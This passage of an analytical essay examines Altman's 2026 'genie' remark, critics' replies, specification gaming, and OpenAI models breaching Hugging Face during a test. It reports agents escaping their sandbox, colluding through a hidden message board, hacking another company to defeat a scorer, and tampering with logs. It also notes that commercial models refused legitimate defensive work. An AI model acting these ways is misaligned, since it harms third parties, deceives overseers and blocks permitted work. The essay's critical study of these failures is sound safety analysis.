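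The two versions also differ on what sharing means. In RT's version, Altman wants many more people to have many more wishes, which suggests separate users each asking for what they want. Wallstreetcn has him wanting all of humanity to choose the direction together, which is more like politics. Either could easily happen without the other; for instance, an elected body might set the rules for a machine that very few people use.

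### The warning about concentrated power

The two Turkish reports, published nineteen minutes apart on 27 July, included both the genie and the warning but differed in emphasis. Haberler used the headline "We are close to the genie that will grant every wish" and added in its summary that developers should aim for cheap and widespread access and avoid authoritarianism. Kaya, in the business daily Dünya, led with Altman's phrase about one of his greatest fears and mentioned the genie second, as part of the explanation.

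Dünya therefore presented the genie as a reason to worry, while RT and 3DM left out Altman's warning about monopoly. Neither version misquotes him, but without the warning, his argument for wide access sounds like a sales pitch for next year's product.

Some English-language outlets reported Altman's warning but left out the genie remark. Business Insider ran a separate story on his fear that a small number of companies will control AI, and Yahoo republished it. The Indian Express mentioned both AI authoritarianism and the singularity in one headline.

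Al Jazeera's *Sam Altman says AI has entered 'singularity'* reads this part of the interview differently. It quotes Altman as saying that some of the "alternative visions painted by other companies are quite terrifying" and that he would make sure somebody pushed back against them. Al Jazeera presents this as criticism of AI leaders who warn that the technology may be dangerous, and suggests he had Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, in mind. On 4 June Anthropic had written that it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing AI development. But the quoted words fit Altman's complaint about monopoly at least as well, because he was describing visions of the future, and he had been objecting to one in which a few cautious firms run AI for everyone else. He may have meant both, since in his view the people who stress the dangers are also the most likely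 to end up arguing for control by a few.

### Why the singularity got the bigger headlines

PULSE's list contains 25 headlines from 20 outlets. Seventeen mention the singularity, and two, from Inshorts and The News International, mention the genie. The list exaggerates the imbalance somewhat, because the tracker built it around a Business Insider headline about the singularity. It is also almost entirely in English, and several entries are reprints. Still, none of the largest outlets on it, such as ABC News, Forbes or Al Jazeera, put the genie in a headline.

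The singularity was more newsworthy than the genie. It was linked to an event reported only days before, the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's own models. Famous people also disagreed about the singularity, while nobody of their standing except Altman was talking about genies. Elon Musk had posted that we are in the singularity, and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had told a conference in May that humanity was in its "foothills". According to The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, had dismissed such talk as "made up".

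Reporters also used films to explain the singularity. Al Jazeera cited *Transcendence*, *Ex Machina* and *The Matrix*, and the Malaysian outlet SAYS cited the *Terminator* series. In most of these stories the machines turn on people, while Altman had told Morse that he expected the singularity to be "hugely positive". Al Jazeera reported this, and also that he was describing a gradual change. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO on AI surpassing human intelligence* (2026) spent under two minutes on the subject, and its summary calls the singularity a major turning point. The summary also mentions that Altman was about to show the Trump administration OpenAI's newest model, a demonstration that was arguably better evidence of what was "close" than either metaphor.

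The Week, Al Jazeera and Fortune each published at least several hundred words on the interview without mentioning the genie. The critics and defenders discussed below did not mention it either. They addressed only the singularity, so what their arguments imply about the genie has to be inferred.

### One word, several meanings

The inference is harder because the critics were not all denying the same thing. *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI* (Riemer and Peter, 2026) uses "singularity" in the precise sense that the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge gave it in 1993, in which machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence and begins to improve itself, accelerating too fast for humans to predict or control. The Jerusalem Post described the singularity as the moment when AI becomes better than humans at generating results, which is far less demanding. Others included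 a merger of humans with computers, or a loss of human control, in their definitions. Altman meant a gradual process that had already started.

A genie would not need most of what defines a singularity. If human researchers keep building better models by hand, those models might one day grant nearly any wish a computer can grant, without any machine improving itself. Conversely, an AI that improved itself out of all human control would be a singularity by Vinge's definition but might grant nobody's wishes. A critic can therefore be right that the singularity has not arrived without refuting the genie remark. The critic's points about what current systems can do, how they learn and whether people can direct them still apply to the remark.

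### Marcus and the ten tasks

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and one of the best-known critics of the claims made for language models, replied within days. In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, he first objected to journalists treating anything a chief executive says as news, when outlandish claims are practically part of the job. He argued that Altman was merely copying Musk and that none of the executives had defined "singularity". He added that Altman's 2025 essay on the subject contradicts itself and never defines the term either.

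Marcus says that, as far as he knows, he was the only person who had bothered to ask the executives what they meant by the singularity. The same complaint applies to the genie remark. Altman didn't define "any wish" or "close", and most of the outlets that led with the remark repeated it without asking him to.

He then went through several possible definitions and argued that AI in July 2026 met none of them. The most relevant to the genie comes from the mathematician I. J. Good, who in 1965 imagined an ultraintelligent machine that could far surpass every intellectual activity of any human. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, it could design a better machine, which could then design an even better one. Good concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. This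 is close to Altman's genie, since people would only have to ask for what they wanted, though Altman offered only a hope about Good's condition that the machine be docile.

Marcus called the idea that AI had reached this point laughable. He tested it against ten tasks from a bet he had made at the end of 2024 with Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI. An AI as good as the best humans should be able to do all ten, but by Marcus's count, AI in July 2026 could do at most two.

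Marcus's list of ten tasks bears more directly on the genie remark than anything else the critics wrote, because each task is something a person might wish for. But he chose the tasks to be hard. He says that some are within reach of ordinary people and others only of exceptional ones, and he gives prizewinning novels as an example of what the smartest people can do and machines can't. Few people's wishes are that ambitious. A system could fail eight of the tasks and still do most of what its users ask of it in an ordinary week. The score of two out of ten is therefore good evidence against "any wish" read strictly, but much weaker evidence against the claim that AI would soon do virtually any task a typical user requests. Marcus also scored the tasks himself and has criticised OpenAI for years, and a neutral judge might have scored borderline cases differently.

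Marcus's other evidence came from employers. He describes a "Klarna effect", named after the Swedish payments company, in which a firm boasts that AI has let it cut staff and later quietly hires people back. He quoted a Wall Street Journal report that major employers were planning to add people again, with some executives citing "the costs and limitations of AI". Employers have money and strong reasons to use a genie if one is for sale, so their behaviour is informative. If AI is too limited, the genie is not close, but if the problem is cost, something like a genie might already exist for a few tasks and be too expensive for most people. That would bear on Altman's promise of wide access, not on his forecast. Hiring can also rise because AI makes a firm's products cheaper and it sells more of them. Altman expected most jobs to adapt, so rehiring doesn't contradict him as much as Marcus implies.

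Marcus was more reassuring about human control of AI than most of Altman's supporters. He argued that people can still shut AI down whenever they want, and that they don't mainly because of greed. A human at OpenAI had started the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in, and Marcus thought a physical firewall or the company's ordinary safeguards would have prevented it. His argument weakens the claim that humanity is in the singularity, in the sense that AI is beyond human control, but supports Altman's picture of people remaining in charge of what the machine does.

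Marcus expects superintelligence eventually, but most likely not in this decade. If a genie requires superintelligence, as it would for wishes that no human could fulfil, then he and Altman disagree about how close it is. Altman gave no date, however, so his forecast could not be proved wrong by 2030.

In September, Marcus (2026) returned to the problem of predictions whose dates are missing or get moved. *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* quotes a post of 31 August in which Musk said that AI would do anything digital "at a superhuman level by the end of next year". This claim is very close to the genie remark, but it can be tested because it excludes anything that involves moving physical objects and has a deadline at the end of 2027. Marcus pointed out that Musk had made a similar prediction in April 2024, that AI would probably be smarter than any one human around the end of 2025.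 It didn't come true, and Musk had in effect postponed the date by two years. Marcus offered him a million-dollar bet both times and never got an answer.

A record of failed predictions is useful because it helps readers judge how much to discount the next one. Altman's remark gives them nothing to check later, so it is less informative than Musk's predictions and less risky to make.

### Models that stay the same

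Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter, professors at the University of Sydney, made a more technical case. They focused on how language models work, especially the fact that a model stops learning once its developers finish training it.

Training adjusts a model's weights, the billions of numbers it contains, until the model produces good output. After that the weights are fixed. Riemer and Peter observe that the model that broke into Hugging Face was unchanged afterwards and had learned nothing from it. To make it smarter, OpenAI would have to train it again, with new data selected by people, tens of thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of energy. They accept that models now help to improve some parts of their own systems by generating training data, adjusting prompts and writing the software around the model. But in their account people start each of these loops and no model rewrites its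 own weights while running, so the self-improvement in Vinge's definition is missing.

This is correct about how a single model works, but I. J. Good's argument was about a machine that designs its successor. If one model does most of the research for the next, progress could accelerate a great deal even though every model has fixed weights. The human who starts each round may not slow things down much. Riemer and Peter have shown that a model doesn't improve while it is running, but Altman's forecast depended more on how much of the work of building the next model was already being done by AI.

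Altman had been promising an assistant that would know its owner's life and get better at serving it, which is difficult for a model with fixed weights. According to The Week, Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who founded Oxford's former Future of Humanity Institute, told Business Insider that working with current AI is like working with a brilliant and extremely well-educated recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job".

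Developers can partly remedy this by storing notes outside the model and feeding them back in. Riemer and Peter describe a similar method for goals: an agent's goal is stored outside the model, and the surrounding software supplies it again at every step. A new employee with an excellent file on every client can do well on the first day. But some knowledge is hard to write down, such as which of the owner's complaints are serious, and a person picks it up over months without putting it into words. Nobody had yet shown how far notes could replace that kind of learning. The objection is minor if notes can replace most of it. Otherwise, persistent agents will stay at the level of a good temporary worker, and wishes that depend on knowing someone well will be among the last that AI can grant.

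Riemer and Peter also rejected the idea of AI "surpassing" people. In their view, human intelligence belongs to a living body with needs, which learns continuously by acting in the world. A model has no body and no stake in anything, and between prompts it is a static mathematical object. It will outperform nearly everyone at drafting a contract or writing code, but it is hopeless at some things any child can do. They argued that there is "no single ladder" for humans and machines to climb, and that people imagine one because the systems talk as we do, an illusion they call anthropomorphic seduction.

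The unevenness of AI's abilities counts against "any wish", because a person who can wish for anything will eventually wish for something the system does badly. It counts less against "close". Customers only care whether the job gets done, regardless of whether intelligence is one scale or many. Developers can work on the weak points one by one, and a system can book the right flight without being intelligent in the way humans are.

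### Whose goals?

Riemer and Peter also argued that these systems have no goals of their own and act on the ones people give them. Brian Jackson, a research director at the consultancy Info-Tech Research Group, made almost the same argument in the Fortune article by Quiroz-Gutierrez. For Jackson, the singularity has two parts. In the first, AI escapes from its test environment and from human control. In the second, AI sets its own goals and can sustain itself, which he said "didn't happen at all". The models were trying to finish a task that people had given them, and OpenAI was able to shut them down.

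Jackson, Riemer and Peter all point to AI's lack of goals of its own. That works as a reply to talk of the singularity, but it would not answer the genie remark, because Altman's picture requires an AI that works on other people's goals. In the old stories, the trouble with a genie is seldom that it wants something for itself. Jackson seems to have seen this implication, since he went on to say that it matters more whether AI systems stay aligned with human intentions, and that companies should concentrate on governance and on remaining in control.

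Riemer and Peter likewise described the break-in as "a gross failure of security governance" at OpenAI. They disliked the phrase "agent going rogue", which shifts blame from the engineers to the technology. On their account, the machine did what people had built it to do, but in a way nobody had thought to prevent, which is also how wishes go wrong in stories about genies.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a research professor at Cambridge, was less confident about the off switch. He told Al Jazeera that the most advanced models often try to avoid being shut down in tests, and that more capable ones will be better at it. He also said that AI had not reached the singularity, which he defined as AI advancing so fast that it transforms civilisation in ways nobody can predict or control. He preferred Hassabis's image of the foothills, given the breakthroughs in mathematics, the spread of AI in programming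 and the new threats in cybersecurity.

Two members of Congress had introduced an AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, two days before the podcast. It would require American developers to build in a way to slow, suspend or shut down an advanced model that posed a catastrophic risk. Ó hÉigeartaigh supported the idea but pointed out that the Hugging Face attack had gone on for several days before OpenAI noticed, and that a future model could bypass a switch in that time. He also wanted alignment research so that a model would not resist being shut down.

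Jackson took OpenAI's ability to shut the models down as evidence that people still have control, while Ó hÉigeartaigh took the delay as evidence that they might lose it. Marcus thought ordinary precautions would have prevented the break-in altogether. All three readings are reasonable, since Jackson and Marcus were talking about 2026 and Ó hÉigeartaigh was talking mainly about later models. Altman's genie would be a later model, so Ó hÉigeartaigh's worry is more relevant to his claim. Ó hÉigeartaigh also called for global conversations about what future people want, "rather than leaving it in the hands of a small number of companies". Altman, who runs one of those companies, has a similar concern.

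### Qualified support

Some commentators thought Altman was partly right. Robert Szczerba, a technology executive writing in Forbes, conceded that a gentler singularity might already be under way, with AI steadily changing work and research, but he saw no evidence of a runaway cycle beyond human control. According to The Week, he thought current AI already raised the questions that a true singularity would force on people: who controls increasingly autonomous systems, how the benefits are shared, and where humans must keep final authority. Altman's genie remark raises nearly the same questions, whether or not the singularity has begun.

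Bostrom also gave Altman some support. Like Altman, he compared the singularity to crossing an event horizon, and he added that everything seems the same as before to the traveller. He thought AI was showing the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement. If he is right about the horizon, the ordinariness of life in July 2026 was evidence neither for nor against Altman's claim about the singularity, which makes that claim hard to test. Quiroz-Gutierrez noticed a related problem with Altman's gradual version, in which people could treat each new capability as another sign that the transformation has arrived. The genie claim is somewhat easier to test, because a user who makes a wish can see whether anything happens.

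Yaniv Romano, an associate professor at the Technion in Israel, gave the clearest defence of the remark. In The Jerusalem Post's *Has the AI Singularity Already Arrived?* (2026), published on 27 July, he took Altman to mean that AI has become better than people at solving problems. He said there was good evidence that current models could already do this, and gave the example of a mathematical problem that ChatGPT had solved. He was especially struck that people had obtained such results with publicly available software.

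Romano supports Altman's claim more narrowly than the newspaper's headline suggests. He said that a person without a high level of training in the area could not have solved the problem, which leaves open that a specialist could have. It was also a mathematics problem, and in mathematics the person asking can state exactly what would count as an answer. His evidence shows that AI can grant some difficult wishes and that members of the public can ask for them, but it gives little indication of how soon AI will be able to grant vaguer ones.

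He also worried about what happens when models succeed. People can easily see where a model went wrong when it writes code or does a simple task, he told The Jerusalem Post, but they have trouble telling a correct result from a mistake when it does something that people can't normally do. Models can produce thousands of results that the best mathematicians would need years to reach, and checking them takes even longer. He called this the burden of verification. Technion's *What Happens When Artificial Intelligence Solves Problems Humans Cannot?* (2026), a notice that his faculty posted on 6 September, contrasted the seconds needed to produce a result with the months or even years needed to check it.

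This is a serious difficulty with the genie, and none of the hostile critics raised it. The better the machine becomes, the more often its owner will be unable to judge how well it has granted a wish. People can check a seating chart by looking at it, but someone who asks for the best treatment for a rare illness may never find out whether a better one existed. Mathematics is an exception because a computer can check each step of a proof written in a formal language, and people then only need to confirm that it proves the right statement. No such checker exists for a business plan or a medical decision, so the owner will have to trust the genie or use a second one to check its answer.

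Romano expected the problem to get worse with time. AI companies now employ some of the world's best mathematicians to check their models' output, and he asked whom they will hire in ten or twenty years, after a generation of scholars has learned by letting AI think for them. He compared future users to children who rely on a parent for answers. Altman had told Morse that people ask for too little, but Romano feared that they would ask for a great deal and lose the ability to judge what they received.

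### What Altman said afterwards

Altman doesn't seem to have answered any of these critics directly, but his later remarks that summer bear on his claim that the genie was close. On 24 August The New World's *OpenAI chief Sam Altman slaps down... OpenAI chief Sam Altman* (2026), an item in a British weekly's column of political and media gossip, accused him of a U-turn over how soon AI would bring world-changing health breakthroughs. The column was making fun of him, and a change of mind can be a sign of honesty. But a major medical advance is about the best example of an early wish that would benefit society broadly. If he now expected such advances later than before, the wishes he wanted granted first were not the ones closest to being possible.

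The other came in mid-September, in an interview about the strain of running the company. According to Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026), he said that safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast OpenAI moves. In July he had warned against people who would use safety as a reason to keep control of AI for themselves. The two positions are compatible, since a company can slow down for good reasons and still share what it has finished. But if safety sets the pace, OpenAI might know how to build a genie and hold it back, so how "close" the genie is would depend partly on its leaders' judgement.

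## Whether a machine grants the wish that was meant: an old problem and the July 2026 breach

The genie appeared in writing about AI long before Altman's remark, mostly as a warning. In these warnings, the genie does exactly what someone asks, and the person regrets asking. Four days before Altman's Relentless interview came out, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into another company's computers to do well on an internal test.

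### Genies before Altman

In 1960, the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics (the study of control and feedback in machines and living things), argued in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* that machines carry out requests literally, as magic does in the Arabian Nights tale of the genie and several other stories. In one of these, "The Monkey's Paw", a father wishes for £200 and gets it as compensation for his son's death in a factory. Wiener's own example was a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner goes bankrupt, surrounded by bottles nobody will buy, before realising that production should have stopped six months earlier.

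Wiener thought speed made this much worse, because you can correct a slow servant halfway through a job, but a fast machine may finish before anyone understands what it is doing. So the owner had better be sure at the start that the machine's purpose is the one people really want, and not merely "a colorful imitation of it".

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, developed the idea in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007). He divided genies into those you can safely ask to do whatever you should wish for, those for which no wish is safe, and those that aren't very powerful or intelligent. His main example is an "Outcome Pump", a mindless device that makes a chosen future more likely. Your mother is trapped in a burning building, so you set the pump to get her as far as possible from the building's centre. It does this by making the gas main explode,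 which hurls her body into the air.

You could add that she must be alive, but she might survive with terrible injuries, so you would have to rule those out too. Each correction leaves out something else you care about. Yudkowsky concluded that a genie is safe only if it judges outcomes by all the values you would use yourself. The pump also has a regret button and is set to make futures in which you press it very unlikely. In the story, a burning beam crushes you before you can reach the button. A machine that scores well when nobody complains can do so by pleasing people or by stopping them from complaining.

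Nick Bostrom made "genie" a technical term in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In his scheme, an oracle answers questions, a genie carries out a command and then waits for the next one, and a sovereign pursues an open-ended mandate without further orders. Altman's description fits the genie, since people make a wish, the computer grants it, and people decide what to wish for next. The original ChatGPT was closer to an oracle. The persistent agent Brockman described, which thinks all day about what it could usefully do, is some way towards a sovereign, though on a very small scale.

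Bostrom didn't think the line between genies and sovereigns was very important for safety. To be safe, a genie would have to work out what its owner wanted even when the command was badly worded, and a machine that could do this reliably could almost as safely run without commands. He also considered a genie that shows its owner a preview of the likely results and asks for confirmation. An agent that drafts an email and asks before sending it is a modest version of this. But a preview is only useful if the owner can tell a good result from a bad one, and Romano feared people would lose that ability.

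### A shorter support queue

The modern name for the genie's fault is specification gaming, which means meeting the literal terms of a task or score while missing its purpose. For example, suppose the manager of an online shop has 100 support tickets waiting and wishes for a shorter queue. The machine measures its success by the number of tickets closed. It could use any of these plans:

| Plan | Tickets closed | Problems solved |
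|---|---|---|
| Write careful replies | 60 | 55 |
| Send standard templates | 90 | 40 |
| Close every ticket unread | 100 | 0 |

If the machine can find only the first two plans, it sends templates. That solves 40 problems when it could have solved 55, a loss of 15. If it then finds that it can close tickets without answering them, it closes them all and the loss rises to 55. The manager's wish and the score are the same in both cases, so the extra loss comes only from the machine finding one more plan.

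Let A be the set of plans the machine can find, M(a) the measured score of a plan a, and V(a) its true value to the user. The machine chooses the plan a* with the highest M. The loss is the highest V of any plan in A, minus V(a*).

A new plan can never lower the best available score, but it can lower the true value of the plan the machine chooses. This could not happen if the machine chose by V. In the example, the score rises from 90 to 100 while the number of solved problems falls from 40 to zero, so a manager who watches only the score will think things are going well. A flawed measure may therefore work well enough with a weak machine and fail with a strong one.

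The manager could try to fix the score by deducting half a point for every ticket closed without a solution. The careful replies would then score 57.5, the templates 65 and closing everything 50, so closing everything no longer wins, but the templates still beat the careful replies. If the deduction is a full point, the scores are 55, 40 and 0, and the careful replies win. But somebody then has to check whether each problem was solved. If the shop relies on customers clicking a "solved" button, the machine may have a fourth plan, which is to click the button for them.

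People can largely avoid this problem with wishes whose results they can check. Chip designers, for example, have verification tools that a support desk lacks. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman said that OpenAI had used its own model to optimise a chip design. A month before a deadline, the team let the model continue without reading exactly what it had changed, because their tools could verify that the design was still correct. When they read the changes afterwards, they found that many had been on their own list of things to try.

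AI developers have the same problem when they train models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. Models trained this way can learn to get high rewards "without actually achieving the intended outcome", which OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) calls reward hacking. About ten years ago, for example, an AI playing a boat-racing game learned to hit the same targets over and over instead of finishing the race. Training can turn a single bad choice, like the one the machine at the support desk makes, into a habit that the model takes to other tasks.

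### Understanding a wish and wanting to fulfil it

Language models make some of this older work look dated. The Outcome Pump had no concept of a mother, but a language model can interpret a request to rescue one the way people mean it. If you ask a good chatbot for a shorter support queue, it is unlikely to suggest closing every ticket unread, and it can explain why that would be a bad idea. Yet as recently as 2023, *The hidden complexity of wishes*, Rational Animations' film of Yudkowsky's essay, said that humanity had no idea how to make AIs follow complex goals that track human values. Someone who uses ChatGPT every day might reasonably find that hard to believe.

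Yudkowsky replies, in a note he later added to *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, that the essay doesn't claim machines would struggle to understand or predict human values. He says the complexity of those values matters because of what we would need to get a superintelligence to *want*. For example, a salesman on commission may understand that you don't need the extended warranty and still sell it to you.

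The reply is correct, but it doesn't show how today's models behave. Training on human writing and human feedback could teach a model both to understand what people mean and to act on it, and in everyday use this seems to work fairly well. In July, OpenAI accidentally ran a harder test of how a model behaves when it is under pressure to get a high score and knows that its users would not approve of the only way to get one.

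### The Hugging Face breach

On 16 July, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of its infrastructure. The company did not yet know who was responsible. The system had accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but the company found no sign of tampering with its public models.

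Its staff used AI agents to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events and work out what had happened. They first tried leading commercial models, but the models' safety rules blocked these legitimate requests because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The staff then switched to GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download and run.

On 21 July OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two of its own models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable internal model, had carried out the attack during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI had reduced the models' usual refusals for the test and had tried to cut them off from the internet. The models reached the internet anyway, broke into Hugging Face and took test solutions from its database. OpenAI described them as "hyperfocused" on finding a solution and willing to go to extreme lengths for "a rather narrow testing goal". Altman said OpenAI had had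 "a significant security incident during evaluation of our models" (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*).

Two longer accounts followed on 26 August. OpenAI summarised its own in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The other, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), is by two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They report that about 1,200 agents found a way to leave one another messages, though OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them joined the attack.

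Many of these agents were trying to do something impossible. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. The agents rarely gave up, and some tried riskier methods the longer they worked. This matters for a machine that is supposed to grant *any* wish, because people will often ask for things nobody can do. A good assistant should admit when it can't help, and training that rewards only success will not teach it to do so.

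The agents soon found a way to produce the correct answers without doing the work. But they had read that the scorer would also check whether they had reached the answers in the intended way, so they spent days looking for a way to fool this second check. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. In July, OpenAI had instead described the attack as a search for solutions.

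OpenAI's version of the test didn't include the second check. The agents broke into another company to defeat that check, and the break-in didn't improve their scores.

The agents also seem to have known they shouldn't be doing it. Models like these write out their reasoning as they work, and OpenAI published parts of it. One agent noted that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" and "could be risky", then added, "Yet goal solution." Another recognised that it should not harm real infrastructure, and paused. A different agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the paused agent took this as permission to carry on. Wijk and colleagues found that over 90% of the agents active at the height of the attack quickly joined in, despite realising that it was unethical and outside their task.

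A model's written reasoning may not fully reveal what drives its behaviour, but this is strong evidence that the agents understood roughly what OpenAI wanted and did something else, as Yudkowsky's reply would suggest. But some agents refused. One called the attack "clearly unethical" and added, "We won't." Others objected to particular tactics, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. So the models had some tendency to respect the purpose of their task, but it was unreliable.

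### A failure of security or of alignment?

Hugging Face reported the intrusion to the police before it knew that OpenAI was involved. That makes it hard to believe the people who, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez, dismissed the breach as a marketing stunt. A better argument is that OpenAI simply had poor security. Jackson, for instance, saw the models as pursuing a task that people had given them, and on that view the obvious remedy is a stronger test environment.

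Stratechery pressed Brockman on why OpenAI, which had been talking since February about the arrival of models with strong hacking skills, hadn't used such models to check whether its own test environment was secure. Brockman replied that the models did have a sandbox, an isolated environment for running them, and had found very creative ways out of it. He added that the models of a few months earlier would have been much less useful for finding the sandbox's weaknesses. I don't find this defence very convincing, because a company that tests how well its models can break into systems should expect them to try to break out of the sandbox too.

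OpenAI also missed several warnings. In late May, one of its teams noticed agents leaving messages and reaching the internet. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June, and that the staff on call traced the activity to the agents' message board but let the test continue. When agents caused an outage a week later, the leaders handling it did not know that the message board existed. They fixed what they could see and restarted the tests. The agents were inside Hugging Face's systems by 11 July, but OpenAI did not discover what they were doing until 19 July. Wiener had worried about machines too fast for people to interrupt, but OpenAI had weeks to interrupt these agents, and the people who could have done so didn't understand what was going on.

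Outsiders will find it harder to judge how well OpenAI handled those early signs. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked the independent investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July, which left its response to the warnings in May and June outside their remit. The investigators took no payment and said that, except where they noted it, OpenAI had not removed anything important to their conclusions.

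Other critics thought better security would not address the main problem. *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, a post on the forum LessWrong, complains that OpenAI thinks its problem is "mostly prosaic" and that its technical report includes almost none of the models' actual reasoning. The post is right that stronger security would not remove the underlying tendency to cheat. OpenAI found that complex cheating became more common during one of the training runs behind the internal model, and that training then reinforced it.

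There is also good evidence that ordinary safeguards help a lot. OpenAI later measured how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure during the same kind of test. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT normally uses. OpenAI's monitoring of written reasoning, which it had not applied to these tests, would have raised an alarm more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. So a ChatGPT customer was probably much safer than the July breach suggests. But a genie used by everyone would need an extremely low failure rate. If people gave their agents a billion tasks a day and one in a million went badly wrong, that would be a thousand serious failures a day.

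I think the breach was a failure of both security and alignment. Better isolation and monitoring would probably have prevented it, which is reassuring about models like these. But OpenAI needed those safeguards because it couldn't rely on its models to stop when they recognized that they should. A genie that works for you all day can't be isolated in the same way, because its usefulness depends on access to things like your email and bank account.

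### "More important than any company's momentum"

OpenAI called the breach a "warning shot". On 18 August it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned training run was still on hold. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that this was the first time OpenAI had paused any AI development over safety. The company told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". It had another reason to slow down, because an unreleased model, Astra, appeared to have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety policy.

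OpenAI also began to monitor all training and tests in which models at least as capable as Sol use tools. If the monitoring system raises its most serious alarm, staff should pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the compute used to run the monitored models. That is a lot of compute for a company that had closed Sora for lack of chips, and it suggests that OpenAI was taking the problem seriously.

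The changes to training are more relevant to the genie. OpenAI is expanding its use of graders that assess how a model completed a task as well as whether it succeeded, and that reward it for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping. This approach works if the grader can recognise bad behaviour but, like the penalty for unsolved tickets, it also rewards a model that learns to hide its methods from the grader.

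People want an assistant that persists, though one that gives up easily would be safer. The day before it disclosed the breach, OpenAI published *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), about the limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. It explains that persistence lets such models solve difficult open problems but also gives them more opportunities to take unwanted actions. OpenAI had paused access to the model after seeing failures that its existing tests had missed. It then wrote new tests and gave users more ways to see and control what the model was doing.

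Altman discussed the slowdown with the journalist Alex Heath for TIME's *Inside OpenAI's Reboot* (26 August 2026). "Getting AI safety right is more important than any company's momentum," he told Heath, who quotes the line in Sources' *Sam Altman on OpenAI's next model and the AI backlash*. Altman also admitted to "some missteps as a company", but according to ThePrint's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is slowing down* (2026), he meant OpenAI's products and an early stage of model training, not the breach.

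In July, Altman imagined human preferences and values always guiding the technology. In early September he sounded more worried. "We are just sailing in unknown waters," he said in Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026), which reports that he expected companies like his to have to slow their releases so their controls could catch up with their models. Brockman still described human control as a "core invariant" to maintain forever. That is a good aim, but OpenAI had just lost control of hundreds of agents for several days without noticing.

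OpenAI still had no complete solution by late October, when Altman appeared on a podcast hosted by John Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe. According to the episode's summary in Cheeky Pint (2026), *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence*, he explained why sandboxing superhuman models is "an unsolved safety dilemma". This would be a dilemma because, to learn what a model can do before release, developers have to let it try dangerous things somewhere, but the more capable it is, the less they can trust the place where they test it. They could cut it off from everything, but then they would learn less about how it behaves in actual use.

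Collison also asked whether it had been a mistake to train models in hacking at all. Altman conceded that people could fairly ask "who asked for this?" and said the AI industry had not done a great job of explaining why the technology was worth its possible harms.

### Other companies and later models

OpenAI is unlikely to remain the only company with this problem. In its August account, OpenAI said that reward hacking occurs in today's most advanced language models and that it expected many models from other developers, including open-source ones, to match its own models' abilities soon. A developer with weaker monitoring could then have a similar breach and take even longer to notice it. OpenAI also warned that people might use such models to carry out attacks on purpose. Stronger containment at OpenAI would not prevent breaches or attacks involving other developers' models.

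Later models may also be better at hiding what they do. Wijk and colleagues found that at least 20% of the agents they studied showed clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions, and some did so on a small scale. In every case they saw, the agents' stated aim was to fool the automated scorer, not a human. That is somewhat reassuring, but a future model that learns people also check its work might try to fool them too in order to get a high score.

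## Which wishes AI could grant by December 2026

AI's record in the months after the interview is a rough test of Altman's claim that OpenAI was close to making a genie that could grant any wish. Between August and early December 2026, AI settled some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, and OpenAI began selling agents that run errands without waiting for instructions. AI helped much less with wishes whose results are hard to judge.

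Developers need a reliable score to train a model, and users need a way to tell good results from bad ones. A computer can check a formal proof for little money, and a laboratory can spend more to test whether a new protein works as intended, but nobody has a reliable test of whether a new program was worth writing.

### Ten theorems and a fluid

The usual language for computer-checked proofs is Lean. Its core program, called the kernel, checks each step, regardless of who wrote the proof.

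In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* announced results on subjects from sphere packing to group theory. The AI system produced the arguments, and OpenAI's staff helped prepare the manuscripts and formalize the proofs in Lean.

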